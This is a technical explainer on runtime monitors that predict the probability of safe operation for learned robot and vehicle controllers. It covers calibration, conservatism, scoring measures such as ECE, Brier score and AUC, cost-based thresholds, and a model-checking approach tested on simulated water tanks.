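# Calibration and accuracy of runtime monitors that predict the probability of safe operation

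## What a safety-probability monitor reports

A runtime safety monitor is software that runs beside the controller of a robot or vehicle and reports, moment by moment, how likely the system is to stay safe over a stated future period. Monitors are most needed when engineers have trained the controller instead of writing it. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no rules to inspect, and *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) gives this opacity as a reason for predicting the network's failures while it runs.

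A small car might steer itself around a track by camera, using a neural network controller that receives each image and returns a steering command. A monitor running alongside the controller might display "0.97 safe for the next five seconds". The horizon, which is the length of the future period the probability covers, is five seconds, or 100 steps at 20 images a second. The monitor never chooses an action itself, but if the probability drops below a threshold, a fallback takes over, which may be a simpler controller, a stop or a human driver.

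The car's state at each step is its position, heading, speed and whatever else determines what it does next. The camera turns the state into an observation, here an image. The controller turns the image into a command, and the physics of the car turns the state and command into the next state. The monitor receives the images, and often the commands too, but safety is a condition on the state. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, for example, the simulated racing car is safe when it is on the track surface. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) explains that this makes monitoring difficult, because the safety conditions concern distances, velocities and clearances, which the monitor has to infer from pixels.

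Images and commands both help predict whether the car will stay safe. The current frame shows whether the car is near the edge, and a sequence of past frames shows its speed and direction, which a single frame cannot. Mao and colleagues illustrate how commands help with the example of a car that is halfway through a turn but whose controller has not yet changed the steering angle, which makes the car less likely to complete the turn.

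### The target probability

The quantity that the monitor tries to report is a conditional probability:

P(the system stays safe over the horizon | the observations so far), with the same controller left in charge.

The reported probability is a forecast for the case in which nobody steps in. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) include the controller in the system's equations, so the forecast covers the controller's reactions, mistakes and recoveries. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use the same convention for robot arms in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, where a situation counts as a failure if the learned controller would not complete the task when left to run to the end. If a monitor reports 0.60 and an emergency stop follows, the absence of an accident does not show that the report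 was wrong.

The monitor reports a probability because recent images do not determine the car's true state. Nothing is random in the basic equations of Mao and colleagues. The next state is a function of the present state and the command, the command is a function of the image, and the image is a function of the state, so the present state determines whether the car will leave the track. But the monitor has only the recent images, so it treats the true state as a random draw from what the paper calls a belief distribution, which consists of the states that fit the images, each weighted by how likely it is.

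Suppose that 100 equally likely combinations of position and speed fit the last few images, and that the car stays on the track from 97 of them. The monitor should report 0.97, even though each combination already determines the outcome. Adding a speedometer might narrow the 100 combinations to ten. If the car stays on the track from all ten, the monitor should report 1.00; if it leaves the track from three of them, the monitor should report 0.70. The correct probability therefore depends on the sensors as well as the car, and two monitors with different sensors can disagree without either being wrong.

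*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case in terms of risk, the probability of violating the safety condition within the horizon, which is one minus the safety probability. The ideal monitor reports the average risk over all histories of true states that could have produced the observations, weighted by their likelihood, because this average has the smallest mean squared error of any function of the observations. In one of the paper's toy models, two states produce the same observation, "orange", but the risk is 0 in one and 1 in the other. After an orange reading, the ideal monitor reports the probability of being in the bad state, which is not the correct risk for either state. The paper acknowledges that even an ideal monitor can misjudge an individual case.

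*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) had already set up the problem this way. It assigns a risk to every state, and the monitor estimates the risk of the current state, which it cannot observe. Real systems add randomness, such as sensor noise or a gust of wind. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) also treats the system's dynamics and the behaviour of its sensors as unknown, so the probability averages over these possibilities too. The definition of the probability stays the same when these sources of uncertainty are added.

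### Safe at a step, and safe throughout

"Safe for the next five seconds" can mean that the system stays safe throughout the five seconds or only that it is safe at the end of them, and papers do not always make clear which they mean. Mao and colleagues first describe their goal as predicting the probability that the car will stay on the track for the next k frames, but their formal definition is the probability that the car is safe at frame k, regardless of what happened before then. Cleaveland and colleagues define the stricter event, in which the system avoids the unsafe states at every step up to the horizon.

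The probability that a car is safe at the end of a period can be higher than the probability that it is safe throughout, because the car can leave the track and return. Suppose that being safe means being on the track, and that the next five seconds have 100 equally likely outcomes. In 90 the car never leaves the track, in seven it leaves and returns, and in three it is still off the track at the end. The probability of being safe at the final step is then 0.97, while the probability of being safe throughout is 0.90. Anyone who read the 0.97 as covering the whole period would expect the car to leave the track in three of the 100 outcomes, when it leaves in ten.

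The probability of staying safe throughout is never higher than the probability of being safe at the last step, because every future that is safe throughout is also safe at the last step. As the horizon lengthens, the probability of staying safe throughout can only fall or stay level, but the probability of being safe at the last step can rise again, since a car that is about to run wide may well have recovered ten seconds later.

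Being safe at the last step is equivalent to being safe over the whole period when failure is permanent. In *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Udupa and Fu (2026) define safety over the whole period and note that a failure such as a collision is terminal, meaning that no path leads back to the safe states. A system that is safe at the last step must therefore have been safe at all earlier ones, so their calculation removes the failed futures once, at the end, instead of after every step.

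Whether failure is terminal depends on the experimental setup, even within a single benchmark. In cart-pole, a simulated cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Mao and colleagues count the pole as safe within 6 degrees of upright but let it range over 48 degrees to either side, so a pole at 7 degrees has failed at that step and may still swing back. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) require safety for 20 steps and end the simulation as soon as the pole passes 12 degrees or the cart strays 2.4 units from the centre. A failed run cannot recover in this version, so a run that is safe at step 20 was also safe at every earlier step.

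Separate probabilities for each step are not enough to calculate the probability of staying safe throughout. Suppose the car is on the track with probability 0.99 at each of ten steps. The probability of being safe throughout is 0.99 if the same 1% of futures are off the track at every step, but 0.90 if a different 1% are off at each step. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) uses the collision probabilities at single instants to approximate the fraction of futures that have not yet ended in a collision. The exact fraction depends on the joint distribution over all future collision events, which is infeasible to compute.

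*A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (Altendorfer and Wilkmann, 2017) examines methods that compute the probability that two vehicles overlap at a given instant. This differs from the probability of a collision within, say, the next three seconds, because it leaves out paths on which the other vehicle has already entered and left the first vehicle's space. Integrating the instantaneous probability over time does not give a probability either, since the result is in seconds. Some earlier work used the largest instantaneous value in the period, but that is only a lower bound on the collision probability, so it can understate the risk. Altendorfer and Wilkmann instead integrate the rate at which the other vehicle crosses the first vehicle's boundary, which gives an upper bound for the whole period.

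### Labels, probabilities and intervals

Monitors also differ in the form of their output, and Mao and colleagues define three types. A label predictor returns "safe" or "unsafe". A chance predictor returns a probability of safety between 0 and 1. An interval predictor returns a range around that probability, such as 0.95 to 0.99, meant to contain the true probability with a chosen level of confidence.

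A probability can be converted into a label by applying a threshold. Skurka and colleagues, for example, have their monitor raise an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold. This conversion discards information. With a threshold of one half, reports of 0.97 and 0.55 both become "safe", and whoever has to decide about the fallback can't tell them apart. Mao and colleagues conclude from their experiments that predicting the probability is more suitable than predicting a label for camera-driven robots whose future is highly uncertain. Cleaveland and colleagues similarly criticize older monitors as very coarse when they can only return "guaranteed safe", "guaranteed unsafe" or "not sure".

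The interval is a range for the probability of safe operation, though it is easy to misread as a range for the outcome. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so an interval from 0.95 to 0.99 will never contain it. It is also impossible to look up the true probability afterwards to check whether the interval contained it.

Some methods supply only the lower end. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) computes a lower bound on the probability that the system never enters the unsafe region, and updates the bound as observations arrive. If the bound is 0.90, the true probability could be 0.97, so the bound does not mean that one run in ten will fail. The monitor of Lin and colleagues instead predicts a margin, which is how close the system will come to its limits over the horizon, with a negative value for a violation. A small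 margin does not necessarily mean that a violation is likely, since a car can reliably pass 10 centimetres from a wall without hitting it.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another family of tools, which often goes by the same name, monitors learned controllers at runtime for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning observations unlike those in the training data. Neural networks make more mistakes on such inputs, but an unfamiliar input need not lead to a failure. Lin and colleagues illustrated this with a small experiment. They trained a cart-pole controller with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, then varied the gravity and the pole's length and mass, averaging 100 simulations for each setting. In many settings, the likelihood of the resulting motion under the training conditions dropped sharply while the safety margin stayed high. On average, the controller handled changes in the pole's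 mass but did worse under stronger gravity and for a certain range of pole lengths. A detector of out-of-distribution inputs would have raised alarms in many runs that ended safely.

Römer and colleagues make the same criticism of detectors for robot arms, which react to any novel situation even if the controller can handle it. *PREFAIL* (2026), which studies robots that lift and place objects, adds that such methods tend to flag runs as failures too early and too confidently. Römer and colleagues propose raising an alarm only if the recent observations are unfamiliar and the controller's choice of actions is also highly uncertain. This separates harmless novelty from trouble better than the methods they compare it with. The output is still an alarm, though, and they set its thresholds on a small collection of successful runs. This limits how often a successful run triggers an alarm, but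 an operator cannot tell from that alone what share of the runs with an alarm will fail.

A familiar situation can also be unsafe. A car that enters a tight bend too fast may be in a situation that appears hundreds of times in the training data, usually ending with the car on the grass. A safety monitor should report a low probability of safe operation there, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs should not flag it.

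### What the number is for

The monitor's report helps determine how the system responds. Ruchkin and colleagues list switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre and asking a human for help as possible responses. For a car, the obvious mild response is to slow down. In Skurka and colleagues' example, an aircraft is approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground, and the choice is between landing and aborting.

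A window is one prediction together with the stretch of future that decides whether it came true. The monitor can make two kinds of error: a missed failure is an unsafe window that it called safe, and a false alarm is a safe window that it called unsafe. Suppose that an unnecessary fallback causes a loss of 1, a failure causes a loss of 49, and the fallback always prevents the failure. The fallback should then take over when the risk of failure exceeds 1 in 50, which means a safety probability below 0.98. If the true probability is 0.97 but the monitor reports 0.99, the controller keeps driving when it should hand over. Near the threshold, an error in either direction adds little expected loss. Far from it, understating safety adds at most 1 per window, while overstating it can add up to 49.

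This is why many authors want a monitor to be conservative, meaning that at least a fraction p of the windows given probability p turn out safe. Calibration requires the fraction to equal p. Ruchkin and colleagues say that false alarms are safe and missed alarms are not. That seems to understate the harm of false alarms. An aborted landing means another approach, other drivers can run into a car that stops in a traffic lane, and there is little point in having a learned controller if the monitor triggers the fallback every few minutes.

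## Calibration, conservatism and accuracy are different properties

A monitor that always reports the same number can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 windows from the self-steering car, and the car leaves the track in 50 of them. Monitor A reports 0.95 every time. This matches the fraction of windows that are safe, 950 out of 1,000, but it doesn't distinguish the 50 dangerous windows from the others.

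Three other monitors receive the same images and divide the windows into two groups of 900 easy windows with 9 failures and 100 hard windows with 41 failures. These counts represent long-run frequencies, so the example has no sampling error. Monitor B reports the true safe fraction of each group, which is 0.99 for the easy windows and 0.59 for the hard ones. Monitor C reports 0.09 less than B for each group. Monitor D reports 0.999 for the easy windows and 0.50 for the hard ones.

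### Calibrated, conservative and cautious

Cleaveland and colleagues call a monitor calibrated if, for every probability p that it reports,

P(safe | report = p) = p

and conservative if

P(safe | report = p) ≥ p.

Every calibrated monitor is therefore also conservative, but a conservative monitor may not be calibrated. A and B are both calibrated and conservative. C is conservative but not calibrated, because 99% of the windows it rates at 0.90 are safe, as are 59% of those it rates at 0.50. D is neither, because only 99% of the windows it rates at 0.999 are safe.

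A monitor has to be conservative at each value it reports, and a low average report does not establish this. D's average report is 0.9491, slightly below the 0.95 of windows that are safe, but D is overconfident on the easy windows. Its reports imply 0.9 failures there, and 9 occur. On the hard windows, its reports imply 50 failures and only 41 occur, which offsets the overconfidence in the average. The error on the easy windows is the dangerous one, because a report of 0.999 keeps the controller in charge.

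Even the definition of conservatism averages over all windows with the same report. This is why A qualifies, although it reports 0.95 for hard windows that are safe only 59% of the time. The stricter definition of Skurka and colleagues excludes such a monitor. Let M(τ) be the risk that a monitor reports after the observation sequence τ, and M*(τ) the risk that the ideal monitor would report. The monitor is cautious if

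M*(τ) ≤ M(τ) for every observation sequence τ.

Monitor A is calibrated and conservative, but it understates the risk of some hard windows. It reports a risk of 0.05 on every window, while the average risk among the hard windows is 0.41, so the ideal monitor must report at least 0.41 for some of them.

A cautious monitor is always conservative. It never reports a safety probability above the ideal one for any sequence, so its report can't exceed the average ideal probability of the sequences that share that report, which is their safe fraction. A monitor that is both calibrated and cautious must be the ideal monitor. Calibration makes its average report equal the average ideal probability, so any report below the ideal would have to be offset by one above it, and a cautious monitor never reports above the ideal.

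A monitor that always reports a risk of 1 is also cautious, so Skurka and colleagues look for the cautious monitor whose reports are closest, on average, to those of the ideal monitor. Caution is harder to check than calibration. Testers can check calibration by counting how many windows with a report of 0.90 turned out safe. To check caution, they need the risk for each exact sequence of observations, which they can't estimate by counting because an exact sequence of 20 camera images practically never occurs twice. Skurka and colleagues can compare their monitors with the ideal one because their benchmarks come with a known probabilistic model.

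### Four measures

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort n windows into bins of similar reports. If bin k contains nₖ windows with an average report of pₖ, and a fraction qₖ of them are safe, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |pₖ − qₖ|.

Cleaveland and colleagues introduced the expected conservative calibration error (ECCE), which includes only the bins where the monitor overstated safety:

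ECCE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · max(pₖ − qₖ, 0).

With one bin for each reported value, D's ECE is 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.0171. Its ECCE is the first term alone, 0.0081. A and B both have an ECE of zero, although B is far more useful. The ECCE is zero for every conservative monitor, including one that always reports 0 and therefore always triggers the fallback.

The Brier score compares each report pᵢ with its own outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a safe window and 0 for an unsafe one:

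Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. For A, the score is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that the score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster worsens its expected score by reporting anything other than its best estimate. The ECE lacks this property. A monitor that could distinguish B's two groups would not worsen its ECE by reporting 0.95 for both.

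The AUC depends only on how the monitor ranks the windows. It considers every pair of one safe and one unsafe window:

AUC = (pairs where the safe window has the higher report + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs.

The example has 950 × 50 = 47,500 such pairs. B ranks 36,531 of them correctly and ties on 10,438, which gives an AUC of 0.88. A ties on every pair, so its AUC is 0.5. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing transformation of the reports leaves the AUC unchanged, because every pair keeps its order. C and D therefore have the same AUC as B, and so would a monitor that divided all of B's reports by 100. For this reason, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes the AUC as a measure of potential predictive ability.

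| Monitor | Report, easy windows | Report, hard windows | ECE | ECCE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.0331 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.0412 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.0340 | 0.88 |

Plain accuracy, the share of correct labels, would not distinguish these monitors. If a report of at least 0.50 counts as "safe", all four label every window safe and are right 95% of the time. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was still the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of the conferences, while fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

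The measures also ranked monitors differently in an experiment by Cleaveland and colleagues, who simulated two water tanks that must neither overflow nor run dry. One monitor received the true water levels, and another received a probability distribution over the levels, estimated from noisy sensors. The first monitor's ECE was about five times as high (0.0129 against 0.00252), but its Brier score (0.0273 against 0.0275) and AUC (0.870 against 0.867) were marginally better.

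A third monitor, which used only the single best estimate of the levels, was conservative in all of its bins according to the paper, yet its ECCE was 0.00818, about half of its ECE. A positive ECCE means that at least one bin overstated safety. The overstatement may be in bins with fewer than 50 samples, which the paper's calibration plots leave out.

### The two parts of the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell safe windows from unsafe ones, which forecasters call discrimination. Take a group of windows with report p and safe fraction q. Its average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that this equals

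(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second remains even if the monitor reports the correct fraction, because the group contains both safe and unsafe windows. If group k makes up a share wₖ of all windows, and s is the overall safe fraction, adding up the groups gives

Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − s)² + s(1 − s).

These terms have been standard in weather forecasting since Allan Murphy's 1973 work, under the names reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing because a higher value is worse. Resolution measures how far the groups' safe fractions lie from the overall safe fraction, and a higher value improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how common failures are.

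All four monitors predict for the same windows, so each has an uncertainty of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A's resolution is zero because it puts every window in one group. B, C and D use the same two groups, so each has a resolution of 0.0144. Reliability is zero for A and B, 0.0081 for C and 0.0009 for D. D's score, for example, is 0.0009 − 0.0144 + 0.0475 = 0.0340.

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes how to obtain the same parts by comparing scores. Recalibrating C replaces each report with the safe fraction observed for that report. This turns C into B and lowers the Brier score by 0.0081, which is the calibration part. Replacing B's reports with the overall safe fraction turns B into A and raises the score by 0.0144, which is the discrimination part.

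Mao and colleagues write that a lower ECE or Brier score indicates better-calibrated predictions. This is wrong for the Brier score, which also depends on how well the predictions distinguish safe from unsafe operation. A is perfectly calibrated but can't make this distinction, so it has a worse Brier score than C and D, which can make it but are not perfectly calibrated.

A Brier score is also hard to interpret without the failure rate. In the example, a constant report scores 0.0475, so a score of 0.04 is only slightly better. If half the windows were unsafe, a constant report would score 0.25, and 0.04 would be a large improvement. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* suggests using the uncertainty term as a benchmark that a useful forecast has to beat.

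### Errors near 1

D's worst error hardly affects its scores. On 900 of the 1,000 windows, it understates the failure rate tenfold, reporting 1 in 1,000 when the rate is 1 in 100. The ECE measures absolute gaps, and the gap between 0.999 and 0.99 is only 0.009. A monitor that reported 0.509 when the safe fraction was 0.50 would have the same gap, but that error would matter to few users.

The Brier score squares D's overstatement on the easy windows, which shrinks it further, so it adds only 0.00007 to the score. D's understatement on the hard windows, which can cause false alarms but no missed failures, adds 0.0008, 11 times as much. D has a better ECE and Brier score than C, although C is conservative and D is not.

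The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to the actual outcome, and it responds much more strongly to such errors. A failure after a report of 0.99 gives a log loss of 4.6, and a failure after a report of 0.999 gives 6.9. The corresponding squared errors are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Under log loss, D's error on the easy windows adds 0.013 to its average and its error on the hard ones adds 0.002, so their order reverses. The drawback is that one failure after a report of exactly 1 makes the average infinite.

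Testers can also compare failure counts directly. D's reports imply 0.9 failures among the easy windows, but nine occurred, ten times as many. This discrepancy can't be inferred from the ECCE of 0.008.

### How bins change the ECE

The four monitors report at most two values each, so every value can have its own bin. A real monitor may report any number between 0 and 1, so testers have to choose the bins. Cleaveland and colleagues used ten bins of width 0.1. Mao and colleagues placed the boundaries so that each bin contained the same number of windows.

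The position of a single bin boundary can decide the result. Suppose testers use two bins divided at 0.50. If a report of exactly 0.50 belongs to the lower bin, D's two groups stay apart and its ECE is 0.0171. If it belongs to the upper bin, the groups merge, and their average report of 0.9491 is compared with their safe fraction of 0.95. The ECE falls to 0.0009 and the ECCE to zero, so D appears conservative and almost perfectly calibrated.

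Clustered reports make this more likely. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the language model GPT-5.2 mostly stated one of a few confidence values, such as 95 or 100 out of 100, when answering exam questions. Using 20 bins instead of 10 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. Safety monitors probably have a similar problem, because most windows are safe, so most reports should be near 1. With bins of width 0.1, failure risks of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 fall in the same bin, so overstating one can cancel out understating the other.

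*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. For any set of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an experiment with an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

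Limited data can instead make the measured ECE too high. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins accumulate instead of cancelling. Over repeated samples of 900 easy and 100 hard windows, B's measured ECE would average about 0.006 although B is perfectly calibrated. That is more than a third of D's 0.017. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 samples and 15 bins of equal width, and the ECE was consistently well above zero. Using more bins reduces cancellation within each bin but leaves fewer windows in it. They found that the best number of bins grew with the sample size, and that bins with equal counts gave less biased results than bins of equal width.

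Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, do not use bins. They sort the samples by reported probability and subtract each report from its outcome. They then multiply each difference by the next one in the order and average the products. For a calibrated monitor, the products average to zero. Where the monitor overstates safety, neighboring differences both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive.

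The result approximates the average squared calibration error, which is 0.0009 for D. But for 1,000 independent samples, the paper's general bound guarantees the estimate only to within 0.097 at 95% confidence, which is too loose to distinguish D from a calibrated monitor. Chatterjee and Barber also show that when reports cover a continuous range, no method can estimate the calibration error accurately for every possible distribution, however large the sample.

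### From costs to a threshold

Whether these errors matter depends on the threshold at which the fallback takes over, and the threshold follows from the costs. Let M be the loss from a missed failure and F the loss from a false alarm. If the probability of safe operation is p, leaving the controller in charge has an expected loss of (1 − p)M. Handing over to a fallback that always works has an expected loss of pF. The controller should stay in charge as long as its expected loss is no larger, which means

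p ≥ M / (M + F).

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the equivalent formula for classifiers in general. With losses of 49 and 1, the threshold is 0.98, as in the earlier example. If the fallback prevented only half of the failures, the threshold would drop to 0.96.

The formula treats each window as a separate decision. With 20 reports a second and a five-second horizon, one departure from the track makes about 100 overlapping windows unsafe, and a monitor that misses the first of them can often still raise the alarm in time. Engineers who set M to the full loss of a crash for every window would therefore hand over too early.

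The derivation uses the true probability, but users only have the report. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that calibration is enough to justify the substitution: if the decision can depend only on a calibrated report, the best rule is to treat the report as the true probability. This does not make all calibrated monitors equally good. The total losses over the 1,000 windows, with F = 1, are:

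| Monitor | M = 49, threshold 0.98 | M = 199, threshold 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 950 |
| B | 500 | 950 |
| C | 950 | 950 |
| D | 500 | 1,850 |

At the lower threshold, B leaves the controller in charge on the easy windows and misses nine failures, for a loss of 441. It hands over on the hard windows, where 59 alarms are false. C's reported probability never reaches 0.98, so it hands over on every window and performs no better than A. Lowering C's threshold to 0.89 would reduce its loss to 500, because C ranks the windows in the same order as B. Engineers would have to know how far C understates safety to make that correction.

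At a threshold of 0.98, D does as well as B. At 0.995, B hands over control on every window, while D leaves the controller running on the easy ones and misses nine failures, for a loss of 1,791. D's overstatement is harmful only at thresholds above 0.99 and up to 0.999, where the probability it reports and the true fraction lead to different decisions.

This also explains why the Brier score is so insensitive near 1. Flores and colleagues describe it as the loss averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight, up to a constant factor, and D's overstatement matters in less than 1% of that range. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over thresholds plausible for the application. If a car's threshold would never be below 0.95, such a score would include D's overstatement at 0.999 and leave out its understatement at 0.50,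 which would not change any decision.

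## Computing the probability from a model of the system

Engineers who can write equations for how a system moves can calculate its safety probability instead of learning it from past outcomes. The calculation is slow because it has to follow every possible future up to the horizon, and in a car that takes 20 images a second, the monitor has only 50 milliseconds for each report. Cleaveland and colleagues calculate the safety probability of every possible situation before the system runs and store the results in a table. The monitor then only has to look up some entries and average them.

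### Building the table

The state space is the set of all states the system can be in. A car's state space is infinite because its position and speed can take any value in a range, so Cleaveland and colleagues divide it into boxes of equal size. For a car with two state variables, one box might contain every state in which the car is 1.0 to 1.1 metres from the edge of the track and its heading is between 0 and 2 degrees.

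Each box becomes one state of a simplified model. The model allows a transition from one box to another if the system could move from at least one state in the first box to a state in the second. Cars that start in opposite corners of a box may end up in different boxes, so a box usually has several possible successors. The model doesn't assign probabilities to them.

The model needs to include perception errors because the controller acts on the estimated state. To assign probabilities to these errors, engineers simulate the complete system, record the difference between the true and estimated state at each step, and make a histogram of the differences. The histogram might show, for example, that the speed estimate is 2 to 3 metres per second too high in one case out of seven.

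A model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in such a model, then fills in the table. For every box and every command the controller could issue next, it finds the lowest probability of avoiding the unsafe boxes at every step up to the horizon, assuming that the worst of the open choices occurs each time. The real motion always corresponds to one of these choices, so if the error histogram is correct, the real probability of staying safe is at least this minimum.

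At runtime, the state estimator provides a probability b(s) for each state s, and the controller provides a command u. If G is the table, the monitor reports

Σₛ b(s) · G(box of s, u).

A simpler version looks up only the entry for the mean of the estimated distribution. This can give a badly wrong probability. For example, if the car is equally likely to be near the left or right edge of the track, the mean is in the middle, where the table shows a high safety probability.

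### The water-tank test

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on the two simulated water tanks. Each tank has a capacity of 100 units and loses 4.3 units per step, and the controller can add 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. The level sensors are noisy and sometimes read 0 or 100 whatever the true level is. After each reading, a Bayesian filter updates the probability of every possible level and sends the mean of this distribution to the controller.

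With boxes one unit wide, each tank has 101 levels. The two tanks and five combinations of control commands give 101 × 101 × 5 = 51,005 initial states. For a horizon of ten steps, the model checker took about 24 hours with 50 copies running in parallel. A third tank would multiply the number of initial states by at least 101, and at the same speed the calculation would take more than three months.

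The boxes also make the model pessimistic. A tank that starts at 50.5 units and gets no water for ten steps falls to 7.5. In the model, the starting level could be anywhere from 50 to 51, so the level after one step could be in the box from 45 to 46. If the model uses the lowest possible box at every step, the tank loses 5 units per step instead of 4.3. After ten steps it is in the box from 0 to 1, which counts as unsafe because it includes the empty tank. Narrower boxes would reduce this error, but halving their width would quadruple the number of combinations of two levels.

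In 74 of 500 simulated trials, a tank overflowed or ran dry. The monitor that averaged over the filter's distribution had an ECE of 0.0025 and an AUC of 0.867, while the one that used only the mean did worse, with an ECE of 0.0157 and an AUC of 0.828. In one failed trial, a tank overflowed at step 42. The reported probabilities stayed high until about step 30 and then fell, roughly when a ten-step forecast should begin to show the failure.

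The test favored the method because the filter used the tanks' actual dynamics and the actual variance of the sensor noise, so its probabilities should have been close to correct. An estimator that works from camera images has no formula for its own errors.

### The theorem and its gap

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the monitor is conservative under three assumptions. First, the table is conservative, meaning that for every state and command, the system's true safety probability is at least as high as the entry. Second, the state estimator is calibrated, meaning that whenever it gives a state probability q, the system is in that state a fraction q of the time. Third, given the true state, the report carries no further information about whether the system will stay safe.

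The proof starts with the true probability of safety across all windows where the monitor reports p. This is the average of each true state's probability of safety, weighted by how often the state occurs in those windows. The proof replaces each state's frequency with the estimator's probability for that state. It then replaces each state's true probability of safety with its table entry, which can only lower the average. The result is p.

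The table has not been proven conservative. The boxes allow for every possible motion, but the histogram describes only the estimator's average behaviour. Cleaveland and colleagues built the histogram from 100 trials of 50 steps each. If those 5,000 steps were independent, an error that occurs once in 10,000 steps would have about a 60% chance of not appearing in them.

The paper checked the table using the monitor that received the true water levels, because the estimator's errors do not affect that monitor's reports. Its ECCE was 0.0046, which the paper calls strong evidence that the table is conservative. If every entry were conservative, though, the ECCE would be zero apart from chance deviations. The low value shows that the table overstates safety by at most a little on average, although some entries could still be too high.

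A more serious problem is that the calibration assumption is too weak for the proof. Suppose that a system has three states with true safety probabilities of 0, 1 and 0.2, and that the table contains exactly these values. The estimator produces three different distributions, each equally often:

| Estimated probabilities | True frequencies | Report | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
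| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.3, 0, 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The estimator meets the paper's definition of calibration. It assigns the state with safety 0 a probability of 0.5 in two of the rows, where the true frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The same holds for the other two states. Whenever the estimator assigns a state a probability of 0, the system is never in that state. The table is exact, and the true state alone determines the chance of staying safe. All three assumptions therefore hold, yet windows for which the monitor reports 0.50 are safe only 30% of the time.

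The average report and the average true safety in this example are both 0.40, so the errors cancel out overall. But the theorem concerns windows with the same report, and the errors don't cancel out among those. The proof goes wrong where it replaces true frequencies with estimated probabilities. Calibrating each state separately does not guarantee that the two agree once the windows are grouped by report.

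The proof works under a stronger assumption, that whenever the estimator produces a particular distribution, the states occur with exactly the frequencies it gives. Averaging over all distributions that lead to the same report then gives the right frequencies for that report. This assumption is much harder to test, because a distribution over 101 water levels will rarely occur twice.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested only the weaker property. They measured the filter's ECE across all water levels and called the result, 0.00656, negligible. The same measurement would give zero in the counterexample. Even for the weaker property, 0.00656 may be less reassuring than it looks, because the probabilities of the 101 levels add up to 1 and so average about 0.0099. If the calculation pooled all the levels, an estimator that gave every level a probability of zero would have an ECE of about 0.0099.

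Engineers can run a more useful test in simulation, where they know the true state. They can group windows by reported probability and average the table entries for the true states in each group. If this average is below the reported probability in any group, the replacement step has failed. In the counterexample, the average for windows with a reported probability of 0.50 would be 0.30, so the test would detect the failure.

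### When the controller uses the same estimate

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the controller and the monitor usually rely on the same estimate. The outcome can therefore depend on the estimate even when the true state is the same. Suppose a tank holds 92 units and the controller is filling it. If the filter's estimate is 92, the controller stops, because the upper limit for filling is 90. If the estimate is 85, the controller adds 13.5 units, and the tank overflows because its level would be 101.2 after the outflow of 4.3.

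The table accounts for the next command because it has a separate entry for each command. Later commands also depend on the estimate. A filter that is wrong now may still be wrong a few steps later, but the histogram records only how large the errors are, not how long they last.

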